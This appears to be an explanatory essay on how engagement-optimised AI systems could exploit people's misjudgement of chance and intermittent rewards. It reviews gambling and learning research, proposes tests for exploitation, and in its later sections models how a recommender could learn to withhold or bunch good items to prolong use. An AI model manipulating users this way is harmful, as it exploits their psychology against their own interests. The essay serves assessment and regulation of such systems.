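# AI Systems That Exploit Human Misperception of Chance: How to Recognise, Test and Limit Them

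## How people misjudge chance and respond to uncertain rewards

Misperception of chance is a systematic gap between the real odds of an outcome and the odds a person believes or acts on. Psychologists and economists have studied it for decades in lotteries, casinos and laboratories. They have also studied how people and animals keep acting when rewards arrive unpredictably. Casinos make money from both tendencies, and software may now do the same. Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products each user sees, and conversational agents such as chatbots often have an engagement objective, meaning that their developers train or select them for clicks, time spent, return visits or spending. Such a system could learn to exploit both tendencies without anyone designing it to. Because the two tendencies work differently, anyone who has to judge a product or write a rule for it needs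 to understand the psychology first in order to tell whether this is happening and which limits would stop it.

### Expected value and the longshot

The expected value of a gamble is the average amount it would pay over a very large number of plays. It is calculated by multiplying each possible payout by its probability and adding the results: EV = Σ pᵢxᵢ. A 1% chance of $100 has an expected value of $1. A person with a longshot preference pays more than the expected value for a small chance of a large prize, for example $3 for a 1% chance of $100.

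The largest body of evidence comes from racetracks. *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) covers all 6.4 million horse starts in the United States from 1992 to 2001. Bets on horses at odds of 100/1 or longer lost about 61% of the money staked. Random bets lost 23%, and betting on the favourite in every race lost only 5.5%. The track takes a cut of every pool, so some loss is normal, but the cut cannot explain why bets on longshots lose eleven times as much as bets on favourites. At 100/1, a bettor breaks even if the horse wins once in 101 starts, but a 61% loss at those odds means it wins only about once in 259.

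Economists call this pattern the favourite-longshot bias. Researchers have found it in most countries they have studied, including Australia and Britain, and under different betting systems. However, they found no sign of it in about 7,000 races in Hong Kong and Japan.

There are two kinds of explanation for why bettors overpay for long shots. The first is that they know the odds and love risk, or enjoy the thrill and bragging rights of a big win. The second is that they act as if a tiny chance were larger than it is. Nobody can tell these apart using simple bets to win, because an analyst can always fit the same prices exactly with either a curve for how bettors value money or a curve for how they weight probabilities.

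Snowberg and Wolfers used compound bets to separate love of risk from misperception of chance. In an exacta, the bettor names the first and second horses in order. Suppose one horse is at 4/1 and another is at 9/1. Bettors who go by the win odds give the 4/1 horse a 1 in 5 chance of winning and the 9/1 horse a 1 in 10 chance, which becomes a 1 in 8 chance of coming second if the 4/1 horse wins (0.1 ÷ 0.8). Multiplying 1/5 by 1/8 gives 1 in 40, or odds of 39/1. The same calculation for the reverse order gives 44/1. The average odds on offer for such pairs were also 39/1 and 44/1. If bettors loved risk as such, an exacta at 39/1 should have been about as overpriced as a single horse at 39/1, but it was not.

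The misperception model came closer to the real price than the other model for 58% of 197,551 exactas and 71% of 137,756 trifectas (bets on the first three horses in order). That is decent evidence for misperception, though neither model fits well at very long odds. The test cannot distinguish a bettor who has the odds wrong from one who knows them and still gives small chances extra weight. The difference matters a good deal for regulation, because printing the true odds would help only the bettor who has them wrong.

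### How much weight a small chance gets

Laboratory work can settle part of this, because an experimenter can put the odds on the screen. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, showed 25 graduate students a series of gambles, each with its probabilities and its expected value. The students chose between each gamble and a range of sure amounts, and the point at which they switched gave the price of the gamble. Nobody had to guess any odds. The two psychologists then fitted a curve for probability weighting, the weight that a stated probability p gets in a person's decision:

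w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The parameter γ sets how far the curve bends. At γ = 1, the weight equals the probability. For gains, the students' median γ was 0.61.

For a 1% chance, 0.01^0.61 is about 0.0603 and 0.99^0.61 is about 0.9939. They add up to 1.0541, which becomes 1.0903 when raised to the power 1/0.61. Dividing 0.0603 by 1.0903 gives 0.0553, so the person acts as if the 1% chance had a weight of about 5.5%.

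The price a person would put on a gamble depends on how they value money as well as on the weight they give its probability. Tversky and Kahneman used x^0.88 for the value of a gain of x dollars, so each extra dollar adds slightly less value than the one before. A $100 prize has a value of 57.5, which multiplied by the weight of 0.0553 gives 3.18. A sure $3.70 has the same value, so this person would find it about as attractive as a 1% chance of $100, which has an expected value of $1.

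The medians for real students follow the same general pattern, with some misses:

| Gamble | Expected value | Median price students set | Price from the formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% chance of $200 | $2 | $10 | $7.40 |
| 1% chance of $400 | $4 | $12 | $14.90 |
| 5% chance of $100 | $5 | $14 | $10.00 |
| 50% chance of $100 | $50 | $36 | $37.40 |
| 95% chance of $100 | $95 | $78 | $76.90 |

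Students overpaid for small chances and underpaid for large ones. The fit is worst in the top rows, which cover longshots. Tversky and Kahneman considered the curve reliable only for probabilities between 5% and 95%, and warned that people may greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them completely. The 1% example is therefore outside that range. For a one-in-a-million jackpot, the formula gives a weight about 220 times the real chance, and there is no good reason to believe that figure.

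The sample was also small, the students received a flat fee whatever they chose, and the medians hide large differences between people. When offered small chances of a gain, most students took the gamble most of the time, but one took it only 16% of the time. A system that can tell such people apart has more information to exploit than the average curve provides.

An optimiser can also use the curve directly. Wu, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2019), in *Reward-Based Deception with Cognitive Bias*, wrote a program that spreads a fixed budget of rewards around an environment so that a simulated person expects a lot and collects little. The program uses a model of a person and a target, and no knowledge of gambling. In the paper's small worked example, one action has an average reward of 2.3 and another has 2.5. After the weighting, the two seem worth 2.07 and 1.86, so the worse action looks better.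 The effect on behaviour is modest. Under the paper's choice rule, the simulated person picks the worse action about 53% of the time, against 48% for someone who perceives the true averages. No real people took part, and the intended use was police patrols against opportunistic criminals.

### Rewards on a schedule

Longshot preference concerns a single decision to buy a chance. Other researchers have studied what happens over hundreds or thousands of actions when only some earn a reward. B. F. Skinner came to the subject one Saturday afternoon in the early 1930s, when he was short of home-made food pellets and began to reward only some of his rats' lever presses. To his surprise, the rats pressed more. For *Schedules of Reinforcement*, Ferster and Skinner (1957) mapped the effect over more than 70,000 recorded hours and about a quarter of a billion responses, mostly from pigeons pecking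 at a lit disc.

A schedule is the rule that determines which responses earn a reward. Skinner's 1957 American Scientist article, *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior*, describes the four basic schedules.

- On a fixed-interval schedule, the first response after a set time earns food. The pigeon nearly stops after each meal and speeds up as the next one falls due.
- On a variable-interval schedule the waiting time changes at random, and the pigeon pecks at a steady rate throughout.
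- On a fixed-ratio schedule, food follows every 210th peck, say. This is piecework. The bird works fast and pauses briefly after each meal.
- On a variable-ratio schedule, food arrives after an unpredictable number of pecks. Skinner put this schedule at the heart of all gambling devices. It produces a very high rate of activity for a slight net reward, and an animal or a gambler will keep going at a net loss.

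Ratio schedules produce more responses than interval schedules because only further responses bring the next reward closer. On an interval schedule, the reward becomes available as time passes, so nothing is lost by waiting, and the first response after a pause is especially likely to be rewarded. Checking a phone for messages resembles an interval schedule, since messages arrive whether or not anyone checks, while scrolling for the next good video is much closer to a ratio schedule.

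Intermittent reward also makes behaviour slow to die out once the rewards stop, which psychologists call resistance to extinction. Skinner reported on a pigeon that had long been fed once every 900 pecks. In the four and a half hours after he disconnected the food, it pecked 73,000 times, enough for 81 meals at the old rate. The schedule was fixed, so infrequent rewards can produce great persistence even when they are predictable.

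Unpredictable rewards also make it harder to detect when rewards have stopped. If every response so far has been rewarded, a single failure suggests that something has changed. But when each response has a 1 in 20 chance of reward, the next 50 responses will all fail about 8% of the time even if nothing has changed, so the person has little evidence for deciding when to quit.

When two options give the same average reward, people tend to choose the erratic one less often while the rewards last, but are slower to leave it after they stop. Intermittent reward is therefore often no more effective than steady reward for people with a choice, though textbooks sometimes suggest otherwise. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how good the alternatives are. An intermittent schedule should hold people best when they have little else to do, and someone testing a product should look at both total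 use and what users do after the rewards stop.

In one of Skinner's experiments, a pigeon received food only if it had waited three minutes since its last peck. The arrangement was unstable because a hungry bird pecked too soon and went hungrier, while a lucky one ate its fill and lost interest. Skinner then varied the required wait in response to the bird's behaviour, which kept one pigeon responding around the clock for 1,500 hours, about two months. The equivalent in a product would be adaptive odds, meaning reward probabilities or timing that change with a user's past behaviour or predicted response. A system with an engagement objective could arrive at such adjustments by trial and error, even if nobody intended them.

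### Reward prediction error

Learning theory offers an account of why an uncertain reward keeps its grip. A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward a person or animal gets and the reward it expected. In the simplest model, the learner holds an expectation V, receives a reward r, and updates:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1, and r − V is the prediction error. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) matched the prediction error to the firing of dopamine neurons in monkeys. The neurons fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. After training, they fired at the signal that preceded the juice and no longer at the juice itself. If the juice did not follow the signal, their firing dropped below its normal level at the moment the juice was due.

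When a reward of 1 always comes, V rises to 1 and the error falls to zero. When it comes a quarter of the time, V settles around 0.25, and each win produces an error of +0.75 and each miss one of −0.25. These errors never stop, so every win is still a surprise even though the learner has the odds exactly right.

Prediction errors average out to zero when the expected reward is accurate, so they do not support the usual popular account, in which each unpredictable reward is a net gain of dopamine. If a reward of 1 arrives a quarter of the time, the error is +0.75 when it arrives and −0.25 when it does not, which averages to zero over many trials. Fiorillo, Tobler and Schultz (2003) did find dopamine activity that built up while monkeys waited for an uncertain reward and was greatest at a 50% chance, but Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005) argued that the build-up could be an artefact of averaging over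 trials. Prediction error therefore explains why uncertain rewards stay vivid, but does not by itself explain why people pay to keep receiving them.

People may overestimate their chance of winning because they learn more from wins than from losses. Suppose a learner updates its expectation twice as strongly after a win as after a loss. If the reward has a 25% chance, the learner's expectation settles at 40%. Anything that makes a loss seem less like a loss would also raise the expectation, and gambling games have several such features.

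### Near misses and related illusions

A near miss is a losing outcome that looks close to a win, such as two cherries with the third just above the line. A near miss in darts suggests that the player's aim is improving, but one on a slot machine carries no information about the next spin. Clark and colleagues (2009), in *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry*, asked volunteers to rate each spin on a simple two-reel machine. The volunteers found near misses less pleasant than clear misses but reported more desire to go on playing after them, though only when they had picked the winning symbol themselves. The evidence on actual persistence is weaker than that on reported desire. Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2020) reviewed half a century of work on near misses, ran new experiments with pigeons and people, and found little support for the claim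 that near misses keep players going. A regulator can reasonably treat near misses as a warning sign, but should not assume a large effect.

Slot machines with many lines can present a loss as a win. A player stakes $1 across twenty lines, one line returns 40 cents, and the machine plays lights and music although the player has lost 60 cents. *Losses Disguised as Wins in Modern Multi-Line Video Slot Machines* (Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues, 2010) measured the sweat response of 40 novice players. Their response to these losses was similar to their response to real wins, and stronger than their response to ordinary losses. Even when the stated chance of a payout is accurate, players can badly miscount their wins.

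Choosing can also mislead people about their chances. Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, had office workers buy $1 lottery tickets. Some chose their own ticket and others took the one the seller handed them. When the seller later asked to buy the tickets back, people who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others wanted $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning. Near misses influenced Clark's volunteers only after they had chosen the symbol, which suggests that these illusions reinforce each other, although one experiment is weak evidence.

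The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a random process must soon make up for a streak, so that black is "due" after a run of red. Ayton and Fischer (2004), in *The Hot Hand Fallacy and the Gambler's Fallacy*, asked people to predict the colours on a simulated roulette wheel. The longer a run of one colour lasted, the more they bet on the other. But after a run of correct guesses, the same people grew more confident that their next guess would also be right. Either belief gives a player a reason to play another round, whether they won or lost the last one.

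### Odds on paper and odds from experience

The experiments on probability weighting all rely on stated odds. Most choices in life come without them, and people then often give rare events too little weight instead of too much. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students the same set of gambles. Half read a description of the odds and payouts. The other half saw two unmarked buttons and could press each as often as they liked, seeing a sample payout each time, before making one choice for real money. One problem offered a choice between a 2.5% chance of 32 points and a 25% chance of 3 points. Of the students who read the odds, 64% chose the 2.5% chance, compared with 12% of those who sampled.

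Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap, and much of it comes from small samples. Students pressed each button about seven times. If each press has a 2.5% chance of a prize, a student who presses seven times has an 84% chance of never seeing one, and so no reason to chase it. In another problem, students chose between a 10% chance of 32 and a sure 3, and 18 of the 25 who sampled the options never saw the 32.

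In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found a smaller, more believable gap, averaging 9.7 percentage points. It was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a sure thing, and close to zero when both options were gambles. The 64-to-12 result comes from a choice between two gambles, so it looks like an outlier. The choice between a longshot and a sure 3, where the share choosing the longshot fell from 48% to 20%, is a better guide. Sampling error was the largest cause that Wulff and colleagues identified, but part of the gap remained after they removed it.

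People who never encounter a rare prize act as if it did not exist, but those who have encountered it may give it too much weight. *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices* (Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur, 2025) points to earlier analyses in which people overweighted rare events they had seen even more than those they had only read about. In the paper's own two experiments, people chose between an option with stated odds and one they had to sample, and this difference in weighting disappeared. Real products often combine description and experience, as when a banner advertises a jackpot while the user accumulates small losses. The direction of the error in such a product is therefore uncertain until it is measured.

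### Two levers, and what knowing the odds can change

A product can therefore exploit longshot preference without using intermittent reward, and vice versa. Longshot preference works at the moment of purchase and needs a prize large enough to tempt people. Experience often weakens it. At odds of 1 in 1,000, about 90% of people who try a hundred times will win nothing, and many will stop caring about the prize. Intermittent reward grows stronger with repeated experience and needs payoffs that come often enough to notice, though they can be tiny.

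They also differ in how much accurate information can help. Showing people the odds may correct a false belief, although Tversky and Kahneman's students overpaid for longshots even when they could see the odds. An intermittent schedule can work without a false belief. The learner with the 25% reward had an accurate expectation, and pigeons presumably have no beliefs about probability.

A field experiment suggests the same is true of people. In *Does Learning About the Mathematics of Gambling Change Gambling Behavior?*, Williams and Connolly (2006) taught probability to 198 university students using examples from gambling. Six months later, these students were better than the comparison groups at calculating odds and resisting gambling fallacies, but they did not gamble less. The study did not isolate the effect of reward schedules, and some students may have understood their expected losses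 and gambled because they enjoyed it. Still, the result is evidence that knowing the odds is not enough to make people gamble less. A rule that makes sellers publish odds, like those some countries have for loot boxes (randomised rewards in games), can correct players' beliefs about their chances without changing the reward schedule.

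## Deciding when a product's use of chance counts as exploitation

The assessor's first job is to find out where chance enters the product and who controls it. Uncertain results alone do not show exploitation, since almost every digital product gives results that its users cannot predict, and most of these products exploit nobody. A product that displays its odds may still be exploitative.

### Listing the chance points

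A chance point is any moment at which users act without knowing what they will get. An assessor can find them by going through the product as a user would and recording five things at each one: the stake (money, time or attention), the prize, the odds, who or what sets the odds, and whether the user can know them. An outcome counts as uncertain if the user cannot predict it, even if the company already knows it. Here is the inventory for one chance point in each of four products, with made-up odds and prices:

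| Chance point | Stake | Prize | Odds | Who or what sets them | Can the user know them? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video feed: swiping to the next video | A few seconds of time and attention | A video the user loves | Perhaps 1 in 10, varying by user and hour | The supply of videos and a ranking model | Roughly, from experience |
| Batched notifications: opening the app to check | Attention | Likes, replies or messages | Depends on what has arrived and when the app releases it | Other people and the release rule | Not unless the company explains the rule |
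| Image generator: paying for another attempt | 10 cents | A usable picture | 1 in 5 for a given request | The model's randomness, the user's wording and the company's settings | Roughly, after many attempts |
| Companion chatbot: sending another message | Time, attention and private feelings | An unusually warm or perceptive reply | Unknown, and may change with the user | Randomness in the model, the designer's settings and training | No |

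The notifications stand out because the company already has the reward and can choose when to deliver it. Suppose a user's photo gets twelve likes in an evening. The app could report each like as it arrives, or it could hold them back and release five, then none, then seven, which turns the same likes into an intermittent reward. Releasing likes at random times puts checking on an interval schedule, while releasing them after a certain number of checks puts it on a ratio schedule, which would make people check more.

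With the image generator, nobody knows the result until the model has run. If the odds of getting a picture worth keeping are 1 in 5, a user needs five attempts on average and spends 50 cents, but about 11% of users will still have no picture worth keeping after ten attempts. The company can work out the odds from its records of which pictures people keep, so it knows far more about them than any single customer.

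### Where the uncertainty comes from

Some uncertainty is unavoidable. A search engine can't always determine whether "jaguar" means the car or the cat, so its results will vary in quality however hard its engineers try. Designers add other uncertainty deliberately, for example by writing a rule that holds likes back for a random time. An assessor can find such a rule in the code or ask the person who wrote it. Uncertainty can also come from an optimiser, meaning a training or selection procedure that kept a pattern because users stayed longer. Nobody wrote that pattern down, so an assessor has to look for it in the system's behaviour and check whether it fades when developers retrain the system for a different target.

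One chance point can have all three sources. In a video feed, tastes are hard to predict, a designer decided to show one video at a time, and a ranking model learned the order. In practice, it can also be hard to separate what people chose from what the model learned. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that a system built only for short-term clicks could still drift towards long-term manipulation, because engineers keep retraining and adjusting it and may favour whatever raises profits. A manager who keeps the more profitable version has made a choice, perhaps without knowing how it affects users.

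The remedy may depend on the source of the uncertainty. If a designer's rule creates it, the company can delete the rule; if an optimiser creates it, the company can change the optimiser's target. But the source does not settle whether the company is exploiting anyone, because a company can exploit even unavoidable uncertainty through its prices, for instance by charging for every failed picture.

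### Accounts of manipulation

Philosophers discuss the wider problem as manipulation, which they usually distinguish from both rational persuasion and coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts of it into three groups, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), an especially influential account, defines manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decisions. Manipulators usually also exploit a weakness in how people decide, and often target individuals, but on this account only the hiddenness is necessary. An influence can be open even if people don't understand the psychology behind it. A graphic warning on a cigarette packet, for example, is open because smokers who see it know roughly why it is there.

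One example from Susser and colleagues involves chance. Uber drivers have to guess where fares will be high, and Uber showed them maps that mixed current demand with predicted demand. Susser and colleagues judge this clearly manipulative. They don't consider it manipulative that Uber sent messages urging drivers to keep going until they reached an arbitrary earnings goal, because drivers could see what the company was doing. If Uber secretly timed such messages for when a driver's bills were due, manipulation would be a worry.

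This account works well for misleading odds but not for open intermittent rewards. People know roughly why casinos install slot machines, yet the variable-ratio schedule still works on them. The account also requires someone to intend the influence to be hidden, but no one has to intend this when an algorithm keeps whichever notification timing brings people back. Susser and colleagues partly address this problem by also discussing "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation.

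Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation need not be hidden. In one example, an expert in targeted advertising sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She knows why she is seeing them, but they still make her doubt her plans. Klenk also worries that if manipulation ends as soon as the target sees through it, governments will be tempted to educate users and leave companies alone. The same temptation exists for products that use chance, because printing odds is cheaper than changing a reward schedule.

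Klenk instead defines manipulation as careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do something and does not care whether the method reveals any reason they might have to do it. This definition fits an engagement objective well, because a procedure that keeps whatever raises return visits takes no account of whether users have a reason to return. Someone must still want them to return, but that can be the company. But the definition is broad. Klenk counts many parents of young children as manipulators and suspects that careless influence is often permissible, so carelessness alone cannot separate exploitation from ordinary marketing.

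Carroll and colleagues had unintended manipulation by AI systems in mind, and describe it using four criteria.

- A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. An analyst can draw a diagram of causes and effects and look for a path from the system's actions to its reward that runs through the user's beliefs or habits. However, a system may never discover everything that its training would reward.
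- A system has intent if its behaviour makes sense as the result of reasoning or planning towards an objective. One possible sign is that it changes tactics to keep its influence when circumstances change. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure this.
- Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Asking them is unreliable because the question may itself prompt a yes, and even the engineers may not know what the system is doing.
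- Harm means that the person would have been better off without the system's action. That requires a comparison, and a random feed, a chronological feed, a competitor's feed and no feed at all may each give a different answer.

A test of intent is hardest to apply to products that learn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tests versions of an interface and keeps those that hold people's attention. It could end up with features that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers reply that such a system manipulates only in a looser sense. Another option is to fault designers for taking too little care to prevent it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that one could also infer intent from a system's foreseeable effects.

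The EU's AI Act bans some harmful manipulation by AI systems. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that the ban covers systems that learn manipulative techniques without any human intending it, but not "merely incidental" behaviour if the provider has taken suitable precautions. An assessor can likewise ask first what the product does to its users, and consider intent only when deciding whom to blame.

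### Three working tests

The philosopher Anne Barnhill, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that for many purposes defining manipulation matters less than finding the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether it is a problem. For products that use chance, we can do much of this with three tests.

The odds test, which draws on the idea of hidden influence, is whether use or spending falls once people understand the odds. The assessor must check that people understood them, because many will skip a line of small print. If people then use the product less, they had probably been acting on a false belief. If nothing changes, the product may still be exploitative, since an intermittent reward can work without a false belief. Use could also rise if the published odds draw attention to a rare prize that people had been ignoring.

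In the withholding test, the assessor checks whether the company could have delivered the same value sooner or more evenly, at no extra cost and without making it worth less, and whether the delay prolongs use. The test draws on incentive and carelessness. Bunching alone is weak evidence of exploitation, because a daily summary at six o'clock also bunches notifications, but a user who asks for one probably checks the app less. The assessor should therefore compare how often people return with and without the delay.

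The regret test covers harm, judged by the person's own wishes. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users how much time they want to spend on a platform next month, and asking later whether they approve of how they have changed. If someone wants to spend 20 hours and spends 45, the 25-hour gap needs explaining. Small regrets also count. *Manipulation and the AI Act* gives the example of a person who stays on a platform instead of doing the laundry, which is trivial once but can add up to years. The test's weakness is that a product may change what people want, so they come to approve of use they would once have rejected. Asking before and after helps but does not solve this problem.

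Together, the tests support two findings. A company exploits misperception of chance if people use the product less or spend less once they understand the odds, and the company could have explained the odds to them. It exploits intermittent reward if it withholds rewards or bunches them together in a way that prolongs use, and people regret the extra use.

Neither finding covers someone who knows the odds of a longshot, overpays for it anyway and has no regrets. Many of Tversky and Kahneman's students might have fit this description. The tests cannot show whether such a person is making a mistake or paying for a thrill, and a regulator who wants to protect them needs a different argument.

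### A clear case, an innocent case and a borderline case

The European Commission describes a hypothetical game that uses AI to study how each child plays and then creates personalised, unpredictable rewards to encourage excessive play. This is a very clear case of exploitation. Digital rewards cost almost nothing to hand out, and the game times them to keep the child playing, so it fails the withholding test. The odds test is hard to run because adaptive odds provide no stable number to explain. Children may not regret their play, since they are bad at judging long-term consequences, so the assessor would look at effects on sleep and schoolwork instead. The Commission treats the game as prohibited because it exploits children's vulnerabilities and can seriously harm them, but says the ban does not cover ordinary AI-enabled games.

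Web search isn't exploitation as long as the engine puts its best guess at the top. The results vary in quality, but the company isn't withholding better ones, and a user who understood how often searches fail would have little reason to search less. Few people regret having looked something up. It would become exploitation if the company rewarded its ranking system for the number of searches per person, because the system could then raise its score by withholding good results so that people had to search again.

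The image generator is a borderline case. Some failed pictures are unavoidable, and someone who pays 50 cents on average for a picture worth $5 to them gets a good deal. But suppose the company advertises with a gallery of its best pictures, so new users expect half their attempts to succeed and a usable picture to cost 20 cents on average. If many of them stop buying when they learn that the real odds are 1 in 5, the company has been profiting from a misperception that it could have corrected. Suppose also that engineers find a setting that raises the odds to 2 in 5 at the same computing cost, which would cut the average price of a usable picture from 50 cents to 25. If the company leaves the setting off because people would buy fewer attempts with it on, it is withholding value. If users also regretted their bills, the product would count as exploitation. With honest advertising and the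 better setting switched on, it would not.

### Is "addictive" a sound category?

None of these tests uses the word "addictive", although lawmakers increasingly do. In *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note that the term "addictive design" now appears in the operative provisions of EU proposals, including the Digital Fairness Act. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a technology think tank, calls the category made up. In a statement of 12 November, it argued that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that no clinical evidence shows these features to cause addiction. It added that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use raises the question of whether books and television are addictive too.

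ITIF is right about the diagnosis, but its point concerns social media, and some products that sell chances are closer to gambling. The World Health Organization recognises both gambling disorder and gaming disorder. This does not show that any particular AI product causes either disorder, but it does make the clinical question relevant to some products with a chance point.

The evidence on causes is weaker than some critics of the industry suggest. AK EUROPA's *Digital Fairness Act* describes a study of Instagram and TikTok for the Vienna Chamber of Labour that treats excessive, "addiction-like" use as a public health issue. The study links such use to depression, anxiety, poor sleep and other problems, and identifies business models and design as causes. But the link cannot show which feature caused the harm, or how much of it exists because unhappy people use their phones more. ITIF's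 objection is therefore valid against anyone who presents "addictive" as a medical finding about a design feature.

Regulators may still have grounds to act without a diagnosis, which consumer law has never required before banning a misleading advertisement. In *Digital Fairness Act*, Albert, Sax and Helberger base their case on users' autonomy, the incentives of businesses that make money from engagement, and how much more companies know than their customers. They would require companies to prove that their designs do not exploit these advantages. This is practical because the companies hold the data needed for the odds and withholding tests.

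Governments can also count harm without a diagnosis. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports a Commission estimate that its proposed measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer harm a year, including the value of lost time. The figure covers much more than addictive design. Counting time as lost also assumes that people would rather have spent it differently, which the regret test is meant to check.

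ITIF's best point is the comparison with books, because heavy use alone does not distinguish a gripping novel from a manipulative feed. The withholding test separates them, because a thriller would be worse if readers learned the murderer's name on page one, whereas likes are just as valuable if they arrive on time. A novel is also the same for every reader and does not change when someone is about to put it down. Television is less clear-cut. A streaming service might cut each episode just before the resolution and start the next one automatically, and viewers might regret watching late into the night. Such a service could fail both the withholding test and the regret test, and there is no good reason to excuse it because it is television.

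ITIF also predicts arbitrary and inconsistent enforcement, and the three tests do not remove that risk. They specify what to measure, but not how far spending must fall or how many users must regret their use before a company has done something wrong. Until regulators set those thresholds, two assessors could reach opposite verdicts on a product from the same data.

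## What a recommender system can learn about uncertain rewards

A company can fail the withholding test without anyone deciding to withhold anything, if its recommender scores better in training when it holds good items back. Whether that happens depends on what the score measures. A system that maximises the next click gains nothing by saving a good video for later, but one that maximises use over the coming weeks might.

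### The next click and the next month

Most recommenders start by predicting clicks. The company logs what each user saw and whether they clicked. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) describes how engineers train a classifier on these records to estimate the probability that a given user will click on a given item. The system then shows the items with the highest probabilities, without taking into account whether the user will come back the next day. If the estimates are 40% for one video and 10% for another, the first video goes to the top of the feed.

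Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over a whole sequence of actions. In a feed, each action is the next item to show, and the system bases its choice on the user's history. Zou, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, built such a system with the online retailer JD.com. Its reward at each step is a weighted sum:

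reward = w₁ × clicks + w₂ × scrolling depth + w₃ × (β / time between visits)

The engineers choose the weights and β, which are constants. The last term is twice as large for a user who returns after one day as for one who returns after two. The system picks the item with the highest expected total of present and future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

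A made-up example shows how the two objectives can favour different videos. Suppose a very good video gets one click now but leaves the user satisfied, so they make only two more clicks later. A mediocre video gets 0.4 of a click on average, and the user keeps looking and makes three more. A next-click system shows the good video, because 1 is more than 0.4. A long-run system that counts later clicks at 0.9 of their value shows the mediocre one, because 0.4 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.1 is more than 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. With other numbers the good video would score higher on both objectives, and in many real feeds it probably does.

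Zou and colleagues included the time between visits because they took a quick return as a sign of satisfaction. It often is, but a user might also return quickly because the last visit left them wanting something they didn't get. The reward is the same in both cases, so training cannot favour one over the other.

Repeated A/B tests can push a company in the same direction even if every version of its feed ranks items by predicted clicks. In an A/B test, the company gives two versions of a product to two random groups of users and keeps the one that does better. Suppose the versions differ in how many mediocre videos come between the good ones, and the company keeps the version with more users left after a month. Over many rounds, the company selects for whatever keeps people using the product that long. Large platforms can also detect effects too small to find in a laboratory study. If about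 half of users return, a test needs roughly 40,000 people per version to reliably detect a difference of one percentage point, and a large platform has hundreds of millions of users.

A system optimised for the next click can still produce intermittent rewards, because its predictions are often wrong and its users get a mixture of hits and misses. But the misses don't help it meet that objective, and better predictions would remove some of them. Training can favour avoidable misses only through a long-run objective or repeated selection on user retention.

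### A model in which bunching pays

A recommender system that optimises for long-run results will learn to favour an uneven feed over a consistent one of the same average quality only if the unevenness itself improves those results. It might do so because people tend to learn more from good surprises than from disappointments, a bias that can also make gamblers overestimate their chances.

Suppose a user keeps a running estimate, Q, of how rewarding the next item will be, on a scale from 0 to 1. After each item, Q moves by a fraction of the reward prediction error, which is the reward minus the estimate. In this illustration, the fraction is 0.3 if the item was better than expected and 0.1 if it was worse.

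If every item is worth 0.2, Q settles at 0.2, because there are no surprises left. Now suppose the feed serves an excellent item worth 1 a fifth of the time, at random, and items worth nothing the rest of the time. The average reward is still 0.2. But Q rises by 0.3 × (1 − Q) with probability 0.2, and falls by 0.1 × Q with probability 0.8. On average it stops moving when the expected rise equals the expected fall:

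0.3 × 0.2 × (1 − Q) = 0.1 × 0.8 × Q

0.06 − 0.06Q = 0.08Q

Q = 0.06 / 0.14 ≈ 0.43

The user now expects more than twice what the feed delivers. More experience will not correct this error, because it comes from the way the user learns. If the best alternative is a book worth 0.3, this user would choose the book when the feed is steady but, on average, choose the feed when it is uneven.

However, a run of misses can drive the user away, which the average does not show. Each miss cuts Q by a tenth, so four in a row take it from 0.43 to 0.28, below the value of the book. Any four items in a row have a 41% chance of all being misses. A user who leaves for good at that point never sees the next excellent item. The feed would do better to serve an excellent item after every fourth miss. Q would then cycle between about 0.36 and 0.55 and never fall below 0.3. In this model, the bunching keeps the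 user, while randomness makes the user more likely to leave. A real user might notice the cycle and leave straight after each excellent item, much as Skinner's pigeons paused after each meal on a fixed-ratio schedule.

| What the feed serves | Average reward | Average Q with rates of 0.3 and 0.1 | Average Q with equal rates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 every time | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 at random, a fifth of the time | 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
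| 1 on every fifth item | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 1 every time | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The bottom row contains the most important limit. If excellent items were free and unlimited, the feed should serve nothing else, and Q would rise to 1. Bunching pays only when something prevents this:

- Excellent items may be scarce. A feed might have ten videos that a user would love today and fifty places to fill.
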